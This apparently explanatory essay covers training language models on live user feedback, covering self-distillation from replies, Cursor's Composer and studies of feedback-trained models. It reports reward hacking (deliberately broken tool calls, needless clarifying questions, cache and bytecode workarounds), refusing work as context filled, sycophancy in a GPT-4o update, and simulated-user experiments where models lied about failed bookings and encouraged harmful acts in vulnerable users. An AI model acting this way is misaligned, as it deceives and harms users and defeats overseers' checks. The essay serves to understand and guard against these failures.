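People compared the step with what the dog usually did, so their feedback behaved more like an advantage than a reward. MacGlashan and colleagues built this into a method called COACH, which uses the feedback in place of the advantage in the policy gradient.

To allow for people's slow reactions, COACH matches feedback with an action from a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a running total of recent gradients, called an eligibility trace, which shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If the factor is 0.9, an action ten steps earlier than another gets about 35 per cent as much credit.

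*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH and found that a feedback delay of just over a second worked, whereas the original used 0.2 seconds. So the right delay depends on the task and the trainers, and for a chatbot or a coding agent it could range from seconds to weeks. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a version of COACH settles on a stable policy if the feedback exactly equals the advantage. Users' votes can match the advantage only roughly, because users see the model's behaviour but not its probabilities.

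Users of a product aren't trying to train it, so they may behave differently from the dog's trainers. If they judge answers against what they are used to, an answer that got a thumbs-up last year may not get one today, and the approval rate can stay flat while the model improves. Old votes then become stale, and importance weighting can't correct for this because it doesn't account for users' lower expectations at the time.

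## Learning from what the user says next

Unlike a vote, a user's next message often shows where a response went wrong. Suppose a user types "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model replies "YES, water is wet." A thumbs-down would count against every word, including the correct "YES". If the user writes "I said YES or NO only", the message makes clear that the answer should have stopped after one word. Such a message can also carry far more information than the one bit in a yes-or-no vote.

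Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, measured how much such detail helps when a model learns to solve problems step by step. Training on critiques that followed the model's own reasoning led to a score 16.11 points higher than training on a yes-or-no reward, and 5.27 points higher than training on the correct solution. The critiques came from another model and were presumably more careful than most users' would be.

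### Re-scoring the old answer

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, get an advantage for every token out of a user's reply, without a reward model or a critic. They give the model the same conversation again, with the reply added to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how likely each token of the old one has become:

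A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's reply, y_i is token i of the answer, and y_<i is the tokens before it. If adding the reply to the context makes a token less likely, that token's advantage is negative, and the policy gradient makes the token less likely even when the reply is absent. The method is a form of self-distillation. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities, and here the teacher is the same model with the reply in its context.

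With invented probabilities, the water example looks like this:

| Token | Probability without the reply | With the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 70% | 80% | +0.13 |
| , (comma) | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| water | 80% | 60% | −0.29 |
| is | 95% | 93% | −0.02 |
| wet | 95% | 94% | −0.01 |

The comma gets most of the blame because the answer should have ended after "YES", which gets a little credit. The words after the comma get little blame because a model that has already written "YES," will probably continue in much the same way whatever the user wanted.

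Training can't directly reward stopping, which was the right choice, because the model didn't stop. Lowering the probability of the comma only frees up probability for all the alternatives. A fuller version of the method compares every possible token's probability at each position, so it would directly favour stopping. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the simpler version and proved that it gives the same update on average if the model wrote the answer itself.

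They also argue that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that the model uses Bayes' rule to infer from the reply which answer came before it. This doesn't fit the water example. Suppose the model gives wordy and one-word answers equally often, and users send this complaint after 40 per cent of the wordy ones and 1 per cent of the one-word ones. The complaint then raises the probability of a wordy answer from 50 to 98 per cent, so training would make wordy answers more common. The method avoids this because the model is prompted to use the reply as guidance, so it depends on how well the model can interpret a complaint and act on it.

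### Results from real conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a collection of about 20,000 real chats selected for signs of what users thought of the answers. About 6,000 had no follow-up message, and the other 14,000 provided around 50,000 examples, each with a conversation, an answer and the user's reply. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data were off-policy for the models in training. Importance weighting was impossible because the dataset doesn't include the probabilities that the GPT models assigned to their answers.

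| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

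AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use an AI judge to compare the model's answers with another model's. ArenaHard's hard prompts are mostly maths and coding. IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

Qwen3-4B had both the largest gain and the clearest loss. Most of the other changes were small, and Kleine Buening and colleagues give no margins of error for them. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the largest rise on it, 1.3 points, means the model followed instructions on about seven more prompts, and the smallest means one more. The gain on AlpacaEval is more convincing because all four models improved.

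The gains did not come from copying GPT's answers. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers directly made it worse on every benchmark. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, and its score on hard prompts fell to 3.1.

The method did less well in an outside test. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated user feedback. Qwen3-8B improved only from 49.17 to 49.56, and a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model fell from 49.81 to 48.69.

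### Taking a verdict and a hint from one reply

Many replies, such as "Thanks, looks good", contain a judgement but no advice. Others, such as an error message that names a line of code, show what to correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore train on two signals in *OpenClaw-RL*. A judge model reads each action and the user message or tool output that followed it. The judge votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the next message contains a real correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint. The model with the hint in its prompt then serves as the teacher, and training adds the two losses with equal weight.

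In the main test, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a style preference that they didn't state in their opening message. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the model's first answer to meet the preference three times in a row.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
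| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Verdicts and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Stored notes (Mem0), no training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Training on hints alone was slow, which the researchers attribute to how few replies contain hints, but adding hints to the verdicts clearly helped. When each user had a separate model, training it was no faster than keeping notes on what the user likes and adding them to the prompt.

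The researchers also found that the shared model needed fewer sessions when the student compared itself with more of the teacher's output. It took 31.0 sessions when the comparison used only the token the model had written, as in the simpler version of self-distillation, and 10.3 when it used the student's four most likely tokens at each position. Hints can also shift probabilities so sharply that training becomes unstable, so the system caps the difference in log-probability for each token. In this test the cap was 1, which would change the comma's −3.00 to −1.

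The preferences in this test were easy to satisfy superficially. The simulated teacher wanted warm comments and recognised them by phrases such as "well done!", so a model could succeed by adding such a phrase. The simulated student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a preference that a developer may not want the model to learn.

### Rewriting the answer

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's RLHI, in which the model revises its original answer in light of the user's follow-up and is then trained with DPO to prefer the revision. The prompt also includes a short summary of the user's tastes, which a model writes from their earlier conversations. When a request has no follow-up, the model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using the summary, and the best and worst become the training pair.

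To find out what the users' words contributed, Jin and colleagues trained another model on answers rewritten from scratch, without the old answer or the follow-up. On AlpacaEval, the untrained model scored 20.9, the one trained on rewrites from scratch 34.7, and the one trained on guided rewrites 35.2, so nearly all of the gain came without the feedback. The feedback mattered more when an AI judge compared the models' answers to real users' requests with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's tastes into account. The model trained on guided rewrites won 52.0 per cent of these comparisons, and the one trained on rewrites from scratch won 46.3 per cent. The summaries also made little difference on AlpacaEval, where the model scored 77.9 with rewards that took them into account and 77.0 with ordinary rewards.

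These results also relied on an existing reward model to discard bad rewrites and poor prompts. Without this filter, the gains from guided rewrites shrank from 23.4 to 2.5 points on the test with users' requests and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the standard benchmarks.

Feedback with little detail also helped. In a separate experiment, simulated users told the model at which step a maths solution first went wrong, but did not correct it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent.

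### Hints inserted by the developer

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar method for a coding agent's long runs. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a "Tool not found" error, carries on, and may still finish the task. One bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward.

Cursor goes back to the turn with the mistake and inserts a short hint into the context, in this case a reminder listing the available tools. With the hint, the model is less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, by reducing the KL divergence between them for that turn only. The ordinary reward for the whole run still applies. Cursor used the method on behaviour ranging from coding style to how the model communicates.

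Cursor describes constructing the hints and doesn't mention taking them from users' replies. Constructing them gives Cursor control over what the model learns, but requires a person or program to find the mistakes. Cursor doesn't report how much the hints improved Composer, so readers can't separate their effect from that of the other changes in the new version.

### Silence and changes of mind

Satisfied users often leave without replying. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations. About 82 per cent contained no explicit feedback, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent positive. A model that learns from replies therefore gets many more corrections than signs of what it should keep doing.

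The amount of feedback in users' follow-ups depends on what counts as feedback. Jin and colleagues also used WildChat, and by their count about 36 per cent of follow-ups were new attempts at the same request with some feedback. In one of their examples, a user inventing a fictional world asked what wearing a hood means there, then how different social classes see it. The second message reads more like a further question than a complaint that the first answer left something out, though it could be either.

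Li and colleagues tried to separate necessary corrections from optional wishes. A model split each user's reply into parts and compared each part with the original request. In real conversations, 19.4 per cent of the parts named something that any correct answer needed, 42.9 per cent added an optional wish, and 37.7 per cent gave no usable direction. The researchers trained one small adapter on the necessary corrections and another to decide when an optional wish applies. On MemoryBench, the Ministral model scored 53.22 with these two adapters and 51.05 with a single adapter trained on both kinds of feedback. Tests with simulated users may make such methods look better than they are, because 97.0 per cent of tasks with simulated users began with fully usable feedback, compared with 50.4 per cent with real users.

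Training on optional wishes as if they were corrections may explain a result from Liu and colleagues. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with or without showing it the complaint, and trained two small models on the rewrites. Showing it the complaint raised scores in three of four cases on a benchmark of short questions, but lowered them in all four on a benchmark of longer, more detailed questions, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may become worse at following clear instructions.

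### Irrelevant, hostile and mistaken replies

Self-distillation works fairly well even when replies are irrelevant. In one example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks for 27 × 4. Since the second question has no bearing on the email, the advantages are close to zero for every token. In some other cases, a change of subject produced slightly positive advantages. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, without selecting for feedback. Its AlpacaEval score still rose from 49.3 to 50.7, but its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

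The researchers did not test hostile replies, and they acknowledge that the method can't distinguish them from honest ones. In a test with simulated users, the model quickly learned a preference for concise, casual answers, and quickly learned the opposite when the user's preference flipped. A malicious user could presumably exploit this flexibility. The researchers suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the reply. Meta's rewriting prompt similarly tells the model to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise.

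The best evidence on unjustified complaints comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained a reward model on users' follow-ups and found that people often complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a request. They corrected about 572 such labels in a dataset of 186,000, or 0.3 per cent. Without this correction, the model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent, while its accuracy on harmless requests, where answering was right, rose from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent. The model had learned to favour answering, even in most cases where it should have preferred a refusal.

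Mistaken users are a particular problem for self-distillation because the teacher is a model that has just read the user's objection. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Every version trained as an assistant sometimes dropped its answer when the user objected. When the objection named an alternative, most of them dropped firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the user insists it is Sydney. If the objection lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 90 to 45 per cent, the correct word gets an advantage of −0.69, and training makes the model less likely to give that answer to the next person who asks.

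Polite replies can be as harmful as hostile ones. In the shopping task of *Learning through Discernment*, an early version of the model that judged users' reactions classified messages such as "thank you so much for trying" as praise. In three of five runs, one to three such mistakes on the first night ruined the shopping model, which mostly stopped completing purchases and never recovered. The next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. This cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that it misread as success from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent, but it also accepted fewer genuine approvals. Four of five shopping models then scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks, nearly as well as those trained on the true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22 because they had too few lessons to learn from, although most of those lessons were still correct.

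## How models exploit the way feedback is collected

Feedback can be missing because a user did not respond, or because the developer's software discarded an example or failed to score it. A model in training can learn to exploit the gaps the software leaves. The clearest published cases come from Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues explained how Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions and described two hacks the model had learned.

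### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's software logs how users respond to Composer's work in the editor, and Cursor's servers gather these responses and convert them into rewards. Cursor uses the rewards to update the model's weights, then runs the new version on its own tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse. These tests include CursorBench, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them. Each cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version that Cursor is updating.

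Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users, the length of the test or any margins of error, or say whether the percentages are relative. They don't give the reward formula either. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano said that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about an output, but he declined to describe the reward.

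The rise in the share of edits that persist is hard to interpret because the measure covers only edits that the agent made. Suppose an agent makes 80 safe edits, of which 90 per cent persist, and 20 risky ones, of which 40 per cent persist. Overall, 80 per cent persist. If the agent stops making half of the risky edits, the share rises to 84 per cent, but users end up with four fewer edits they wanted to keep. Composer did at one point learn to avoid risky edits, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many edits each version made in the test. Chance is probably a lesser problem. If 80 per cent of edits persisted before and the rise is relative, about 7,300 edits per version would be enough to detect it, which is few for a product of Cursor's size.

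### Broken tool calls

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that Cursor's software carries out. Some calls are invalid, for instance because they name a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so these examples could never earn a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

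Training can strengthen an action that never appears in the data, because the probabilities of all the options add up to one. Making the other options less likely therefore makes the missing one more likely. The numbers below illustrate this and are not Cursor's account of what happened.

Suppose that on a hard task, a model makes a real attempt 98 per cent of the time and a broken call, which ends the task, 2 per cent of the time. Real attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time. Success earns +1 and failure −1, so the expected reward of an attempt is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Each option has a logit, an adjustable number that the model converts into a probability. If the developer discards the broken calls, the average gradients for the two logits are

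real attempt: 0.98 × (−0.6) × (1 − 0.98) ≈ −0.012

broken call: 0.98 × (−0.6) × (0 − 0.02) ≈ +0.012

Both gradients come entirely from the real attempts. Training lowers the logit of the real attempt and raises the logit of the broken call by the same amount, although no broken call has ever received a reward. The process also speeds up, because when broken calls make up half of the model's choices, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, about 13 times larger than at the start.

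If the developer instead keeps the broken calls and scores them −1, they contribute gradients of their own:

real attempt: 0.02 × (−1) × (0 − 0.98) ≈ +0.020

broken call: 0.02 × (−1) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ −0.020

Adding these to the first pair gives about +0.008 for the real attempt and −0.008 for the broken call, so the direction reverses. Cursor made this kind of fix by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

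The same arithmetic explains why the habit would appear only on hard tasks. If real attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time, their expected reward is +0.6, and training makes broken calls rarer even when the developer discards those calls. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke its calls deliberately, but the policy gradient can produce this pattern without the model planning it.

The recorded success rate would rise even as the model solved fewer tasks. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the recorded rate starts at 50 per cent. If the model came to make broken calls on every hard task and on none of the easy ones, the recorded rate would rise to 80 per cent, while the share of all tasks that it solved would fall from 49 to 40 per cent.

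A baseline helps only if it reflects how hard the task is. In this example the average reward over all tasks is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. A separate baseline of −0.6 for hard tasks would give real attempts an average advantage of zero and stop broken calls from becoming more common, but it wouldn't make them rarer. Discarding an example in effect gives it an advantage of zero, the same as an average result. On a task that was probably going to fail, that is more than a real attempt would get on average.

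Developers must also choose whether to train on attempts that exceed the maximum length, and some leave them out. *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites one earlier experiment in which leaving them out made outputs grow too quickly, as one would expect if a model can avoid the penalty for a failing attempt by exceeding the limit. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving out such attempts, and kept them in.

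### Questions instead of edits

In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid being penalised for a bad edit by not writing the code. This hack was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often desirable.

Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, Composer still had an incentive to ask, however rarely it edited. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen precipitously without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but they don't say what they changed.

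Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, and that the question gets no credit for any edit that follows. To maximize its reward, the model should then ask whenever its chance of a good edit is below 50 per cent, whether or not the answer would help. In the table, the inconvenience of a question to the user equals a loss of 0.2 in reward, so asking is worthwhile if it improves the expected reward of the edit by more than 0.2.

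| Request | Chance of a good edit now | Chance after asking | Gain from asking | Worth asking? | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 60% | 90% | 0.6 | Yes | Editing |
| Clear but difficult | 40% | 45% | 0.1 | No | Asking |

The reward leads the model to guess when a question would have settled the matter, and to ask questions when the user has little to add.

### The price of doing nothing

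Both hacks gave Composer a way to avoid a likely penalty at no cost. If success earns +1, failure −1 and doing nothing c, a model with a chance p of success gains by acting when

p > (1 + c) / 2

| Reward for doing nothing | The model acts when its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| −0.9 | 5% |
| −1 | 0% |

An autocomplete model should get a reward of 0 when it makes no suggestion, as in Tab's threshold reward, because the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can carry on typing. But when an agent is given a task and does nothing, the user has waited and still has all the work to do. A score of 0 places that outcome halfway between success and failure, when it is usually much closer to failure.

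Scoring every kind of inaction −1 would cause the opposite problem. The model would edit code whenever it had any chance of success, even when the user had only asked how something works. It would also have no incentive to ask questions unless the reward credited them for better edits later. Cursor could treat a broken call as a failure because it doesn't help the user, but the score for a question needs to depend on the situation.

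Cursor now tests whether an agent acts too readily and whether it questions the user too much. *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists one set of tests with ambiguous requests and another with questions that the model should answer without editing any code. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes further tests of when an agent should push back or ask and when it should trust a user who has already confirmed a decision. Users differ in how much questioning they want, so no single penalty for asking questions will suit all of them.

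Not every refusal to act is a reward hack. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a model that began refusing work as its context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. They don't attribute this to a reward, and Cursor reduced it by changing the prompt.

### Hacks as bug reports

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because a model can exploit a flaw anywhere between the logging of a click and the calculation of the reward. But they also think cheating is more likely to be caught in live training, because users who need working code will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, so each attempted hack reveals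 a flaw in the training system that developers can fix.

That conclusion depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both hacks it didn't. Users whose tasks ended in a broken call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor's software discarded those examples, so their annoyance couldn't lower the reward. Cursor noticed the second hack because it was tracking how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the first.

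The argument holds where a failure shows up in a measure that somebody is monitoring, and Cursor monitors several. Heule and Katz describe a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and pasting in an error trace as a bad one. Another system sorts failed tool calls by cause and sends an alert when failures rise well above the usual level for that tool and model.

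A sudden increase in broken calls should set off that alert, but a gradual one might not. Heule and Katz don't say how often Cursor recalculates the usual level, but if it did so with every release, broken calls could grow by 3 per cent each time and double within 24 releases, or five days, without looking abnormal. Neither hack would show up in the Keep Rate, because an agent that proposes no changes contributes nothing to it. The rate would even improve if the agent mainly avoided edits that users were likely to remove.

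Tests before release can miss the problem too. If a tenth of the test tasks are so hard that the model has only a 5 per cent chance of solving each, giving up on all of them would lower its score by about half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. Users also can't report failures they can't see.

The contrast with simulation is also weaker than Jackson and colleagues suggest, because developers can monitor simulated training too. In some of Composer 2.5's simulated tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a program. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find and diagnose these workarounds.

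The Qwen Team at Alibaba reports a large effect from such monitoring in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team added a judge that screened out badly specified tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour, such as retrieving the published solution. Across three versions of a coding benchmark, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, and the share it solved without cheating rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent.

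Live training has an advantage over simulation because it happens in the product itself, so the model has no separate test environment to recognise. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it tries tricks in the simulated one to get a better reward. But live training also exposes real users to each new hack until Cursor fixes it.

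### Longer tasks

When Jackson and colleagues described the system, most Composer sessions were short, and feedback arrived within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect agents to work in the background more, with users checking in every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because each verdict will cover a finished piece of work.

Having users judge finished work should make some hacks harder, such as asking a question instead of doing the task. A question after ten seconds is a minor nuisance, but a user who returns after three hours to find a question and no code has good reason to complain. If the reward reflects that complaint, training will penalize inaction.

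But the verdict has to cover far more actions. Composer 2 can continue past the limit of its context window by summarising its work and starting again from the summary. Cassano says Cursor trains it this way on tasks that run to millions of tokens. Every token in the chain, including those in the summaries, gets the same final reward, which makes credit assignment even harder.

A five-hour cycle is also too short to collect feedback on many long tasks. Suppose each task takes three hours and the user accepts or rejects the result an hour later. Even if Cursor collected data for the full five hours, only tasks that began in the first hour, about a fifth of them, would have feedback by the end. Discarding the rest could repeat the mistake made with broken calls. If failing tasks tend to run longer, more of the failures would be missing from the data, and a model could avoid a penalty by prolonging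 a failing task.

Cursor could hold unfinished tasks over to the next cycle, but it would then be training on feedback about an older version of the model. Jackson and colleagues say this makes training harder and over-optimisation more likely. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen the cycle eventually, although at the time of the interview the company was still trying to shorten it to make training more stable.

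### Other uses of live feedback

Even for Composer, live feedback is a late addition to training. The main reinforcement learning for Composer 2 was in simulated coding sessions. Cassano calls live training inefficient, partly because the processors sit idle for long periods. The model also has to be good before live training starts, since people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback.

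According to Robinson's talk, Cursor also sorts the weaknesses that users report through thumbs ratings and comments, then uses them to design tests and harder training tasks. These complaints don't directly become rewards, so a model has less opportunity to exploit how feedback is logged. But the improvement has to wait until someone builds a suitable task.

Cursor's newer models, which it trains jointly with SpaceXAI, also use data from its product. Cursor says the training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens of real interactions between developers and agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours, but doesn't mention training on users' live reactions.

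Cognition used trials among its own staff to adjust the reward for SWE-check, an agent it trained on a wide range of software bugs. It looked, for example, at how long people took to switch away after starting the agent. For a later model, Cognition gave a small group of users early access and collected their feedback to tune the model's behaviour. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a coding benchmark but also made it overthink and check its own work too much, which the benchmark didn't capture.

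*The Verification Horizon* gives a fuller account of training an agent on real use, though the training used stored records. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company worked with a coding assistant, and used an AI judge to label the engineers' replies. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of replies were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive.

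When the model learned by imitating everything in the records, it averaged 41.8 per cent on three coding benchmarks. Discarding the work that had drawn negative replies lowered the average to 37.2 per cent. Giving that work half weight produced an average of 35.1 per cent, and giving it four-fifths weight produced 44.4 per cent. This erratic pattern may partly reflect noise. The team suggests that even criticised work contains useful material.

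A version of KTO that also imitated the neutral work outperformed plain imitation, scoring 59.8 rather than 54.2 per cent on a public benchmark and 28.1 rather than 14.8 per cent on an internal one.

A model can't change stored records during training, so it can't learn to break a tool call to keep a failure out of the data. But this protection lasts for only one round. The Qwen Team wants each new model's sessions to supply the feedback for training the next model, so a habit that goes unrecorded in one round could spread in the following one. The team considers reward hacking inevitable under prolonged training towards an imperfect goal, and argues that developers must keep improving how they judge a model as the model improves.

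## How models learn to win approval without helping

Composer's two hacks exploited gaps in Cursor's software. A model can also raise its reward by influencing the user, because training favours anything that makes the user more likely to accept an answer, whether or not the answer is better. The model can flatter the user, hide a failure, or give advice that pleases them now but harms them later. Satisfied users have little reason to object, so Cursor's argument that each hack amounts to a bug report is of little help here.

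Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking fails. If it admits this, 20 per cent of users give a thumbs-up. If it says the flight is booked, 80 per cent of the users who believe it give a thumbs-up, and none of those who have found out the truth do. If a share d of users find out before they vote, the approval rates are

honest answer: 0.2

false answer: 0.8 × (1 − d)

The false answer does better whenever d is below 75 per cent, and when people vote within seconds, d is close to zero. Training can reinforce false answers even if the model doesn't plan to deceive anyone. If the model mistakenly reports success after one in a hundred failed bookings, users accept those reports more often than the honest ones, and the policy gradient makes them more common.

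Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or their interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training on a learned reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. For example, if 20 of 100 answers endorse a user's mistake, but 10 of the 25 highest-scoring answers do, training towards the top quarter doubles the share from 20 to 40 per cent. This can happen even if sycophantic answers score worse on average, because training filters out the low-scoring ones.

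### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates with several rewards at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to memory (what the model retains about a user). In an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary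 reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes had probably amplified the shift.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can do this because rewards add up. Suppose the primary reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer, and each of two new changes adds 0.2. With either change alone, flattery still loses 0.1 points, but with both it gains 0.1, and training starts to favour it. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not publish its weights or say how the update behaved without the thumbs reward, so the episode can't show how much the votes contributed.)

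OpenAI's automatic tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It released the model based on the automatic and A/B test results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

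The A/B test was a weak check on this change. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to get better votes should do well on votes, whether it has become more helpful or more flattering.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

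### Simulated users in four settings

The problem was foreseeable. Months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested how far models trained on votes would go to win approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who approved or disapproved of its replies. The researchers then trained it on the clearest successes and failures with KTO, the method for unpaired votes, and used the new version in the next round.

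Another language model played the users, starting from about 128,000 different opening situations. The conversations were only one or two turns long.

| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing about an error | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
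| Advice about a first harmful act, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after going ahead | To play down the risks so that the user went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations, and it was already fairly sycophantic about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers because KTO has no special way of searching for new strategies and can only reinforce what the model happens to produce. Small variations in harmless replies must therefore have been enough to start the process.

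In the booking setting, users couldn't see the model's attempts to use the booking tool, so they couldn't tell when one had failed. Besides lying, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If the user decided not to go, the failure never came up.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which most users gave sensible feedback and a minority approved of harmful encouragement. Each user came with a short description, which suggested that users in the minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent.

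Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the group got smaller. It also occurred when the groups differed in other ways and no description called the users gullible.

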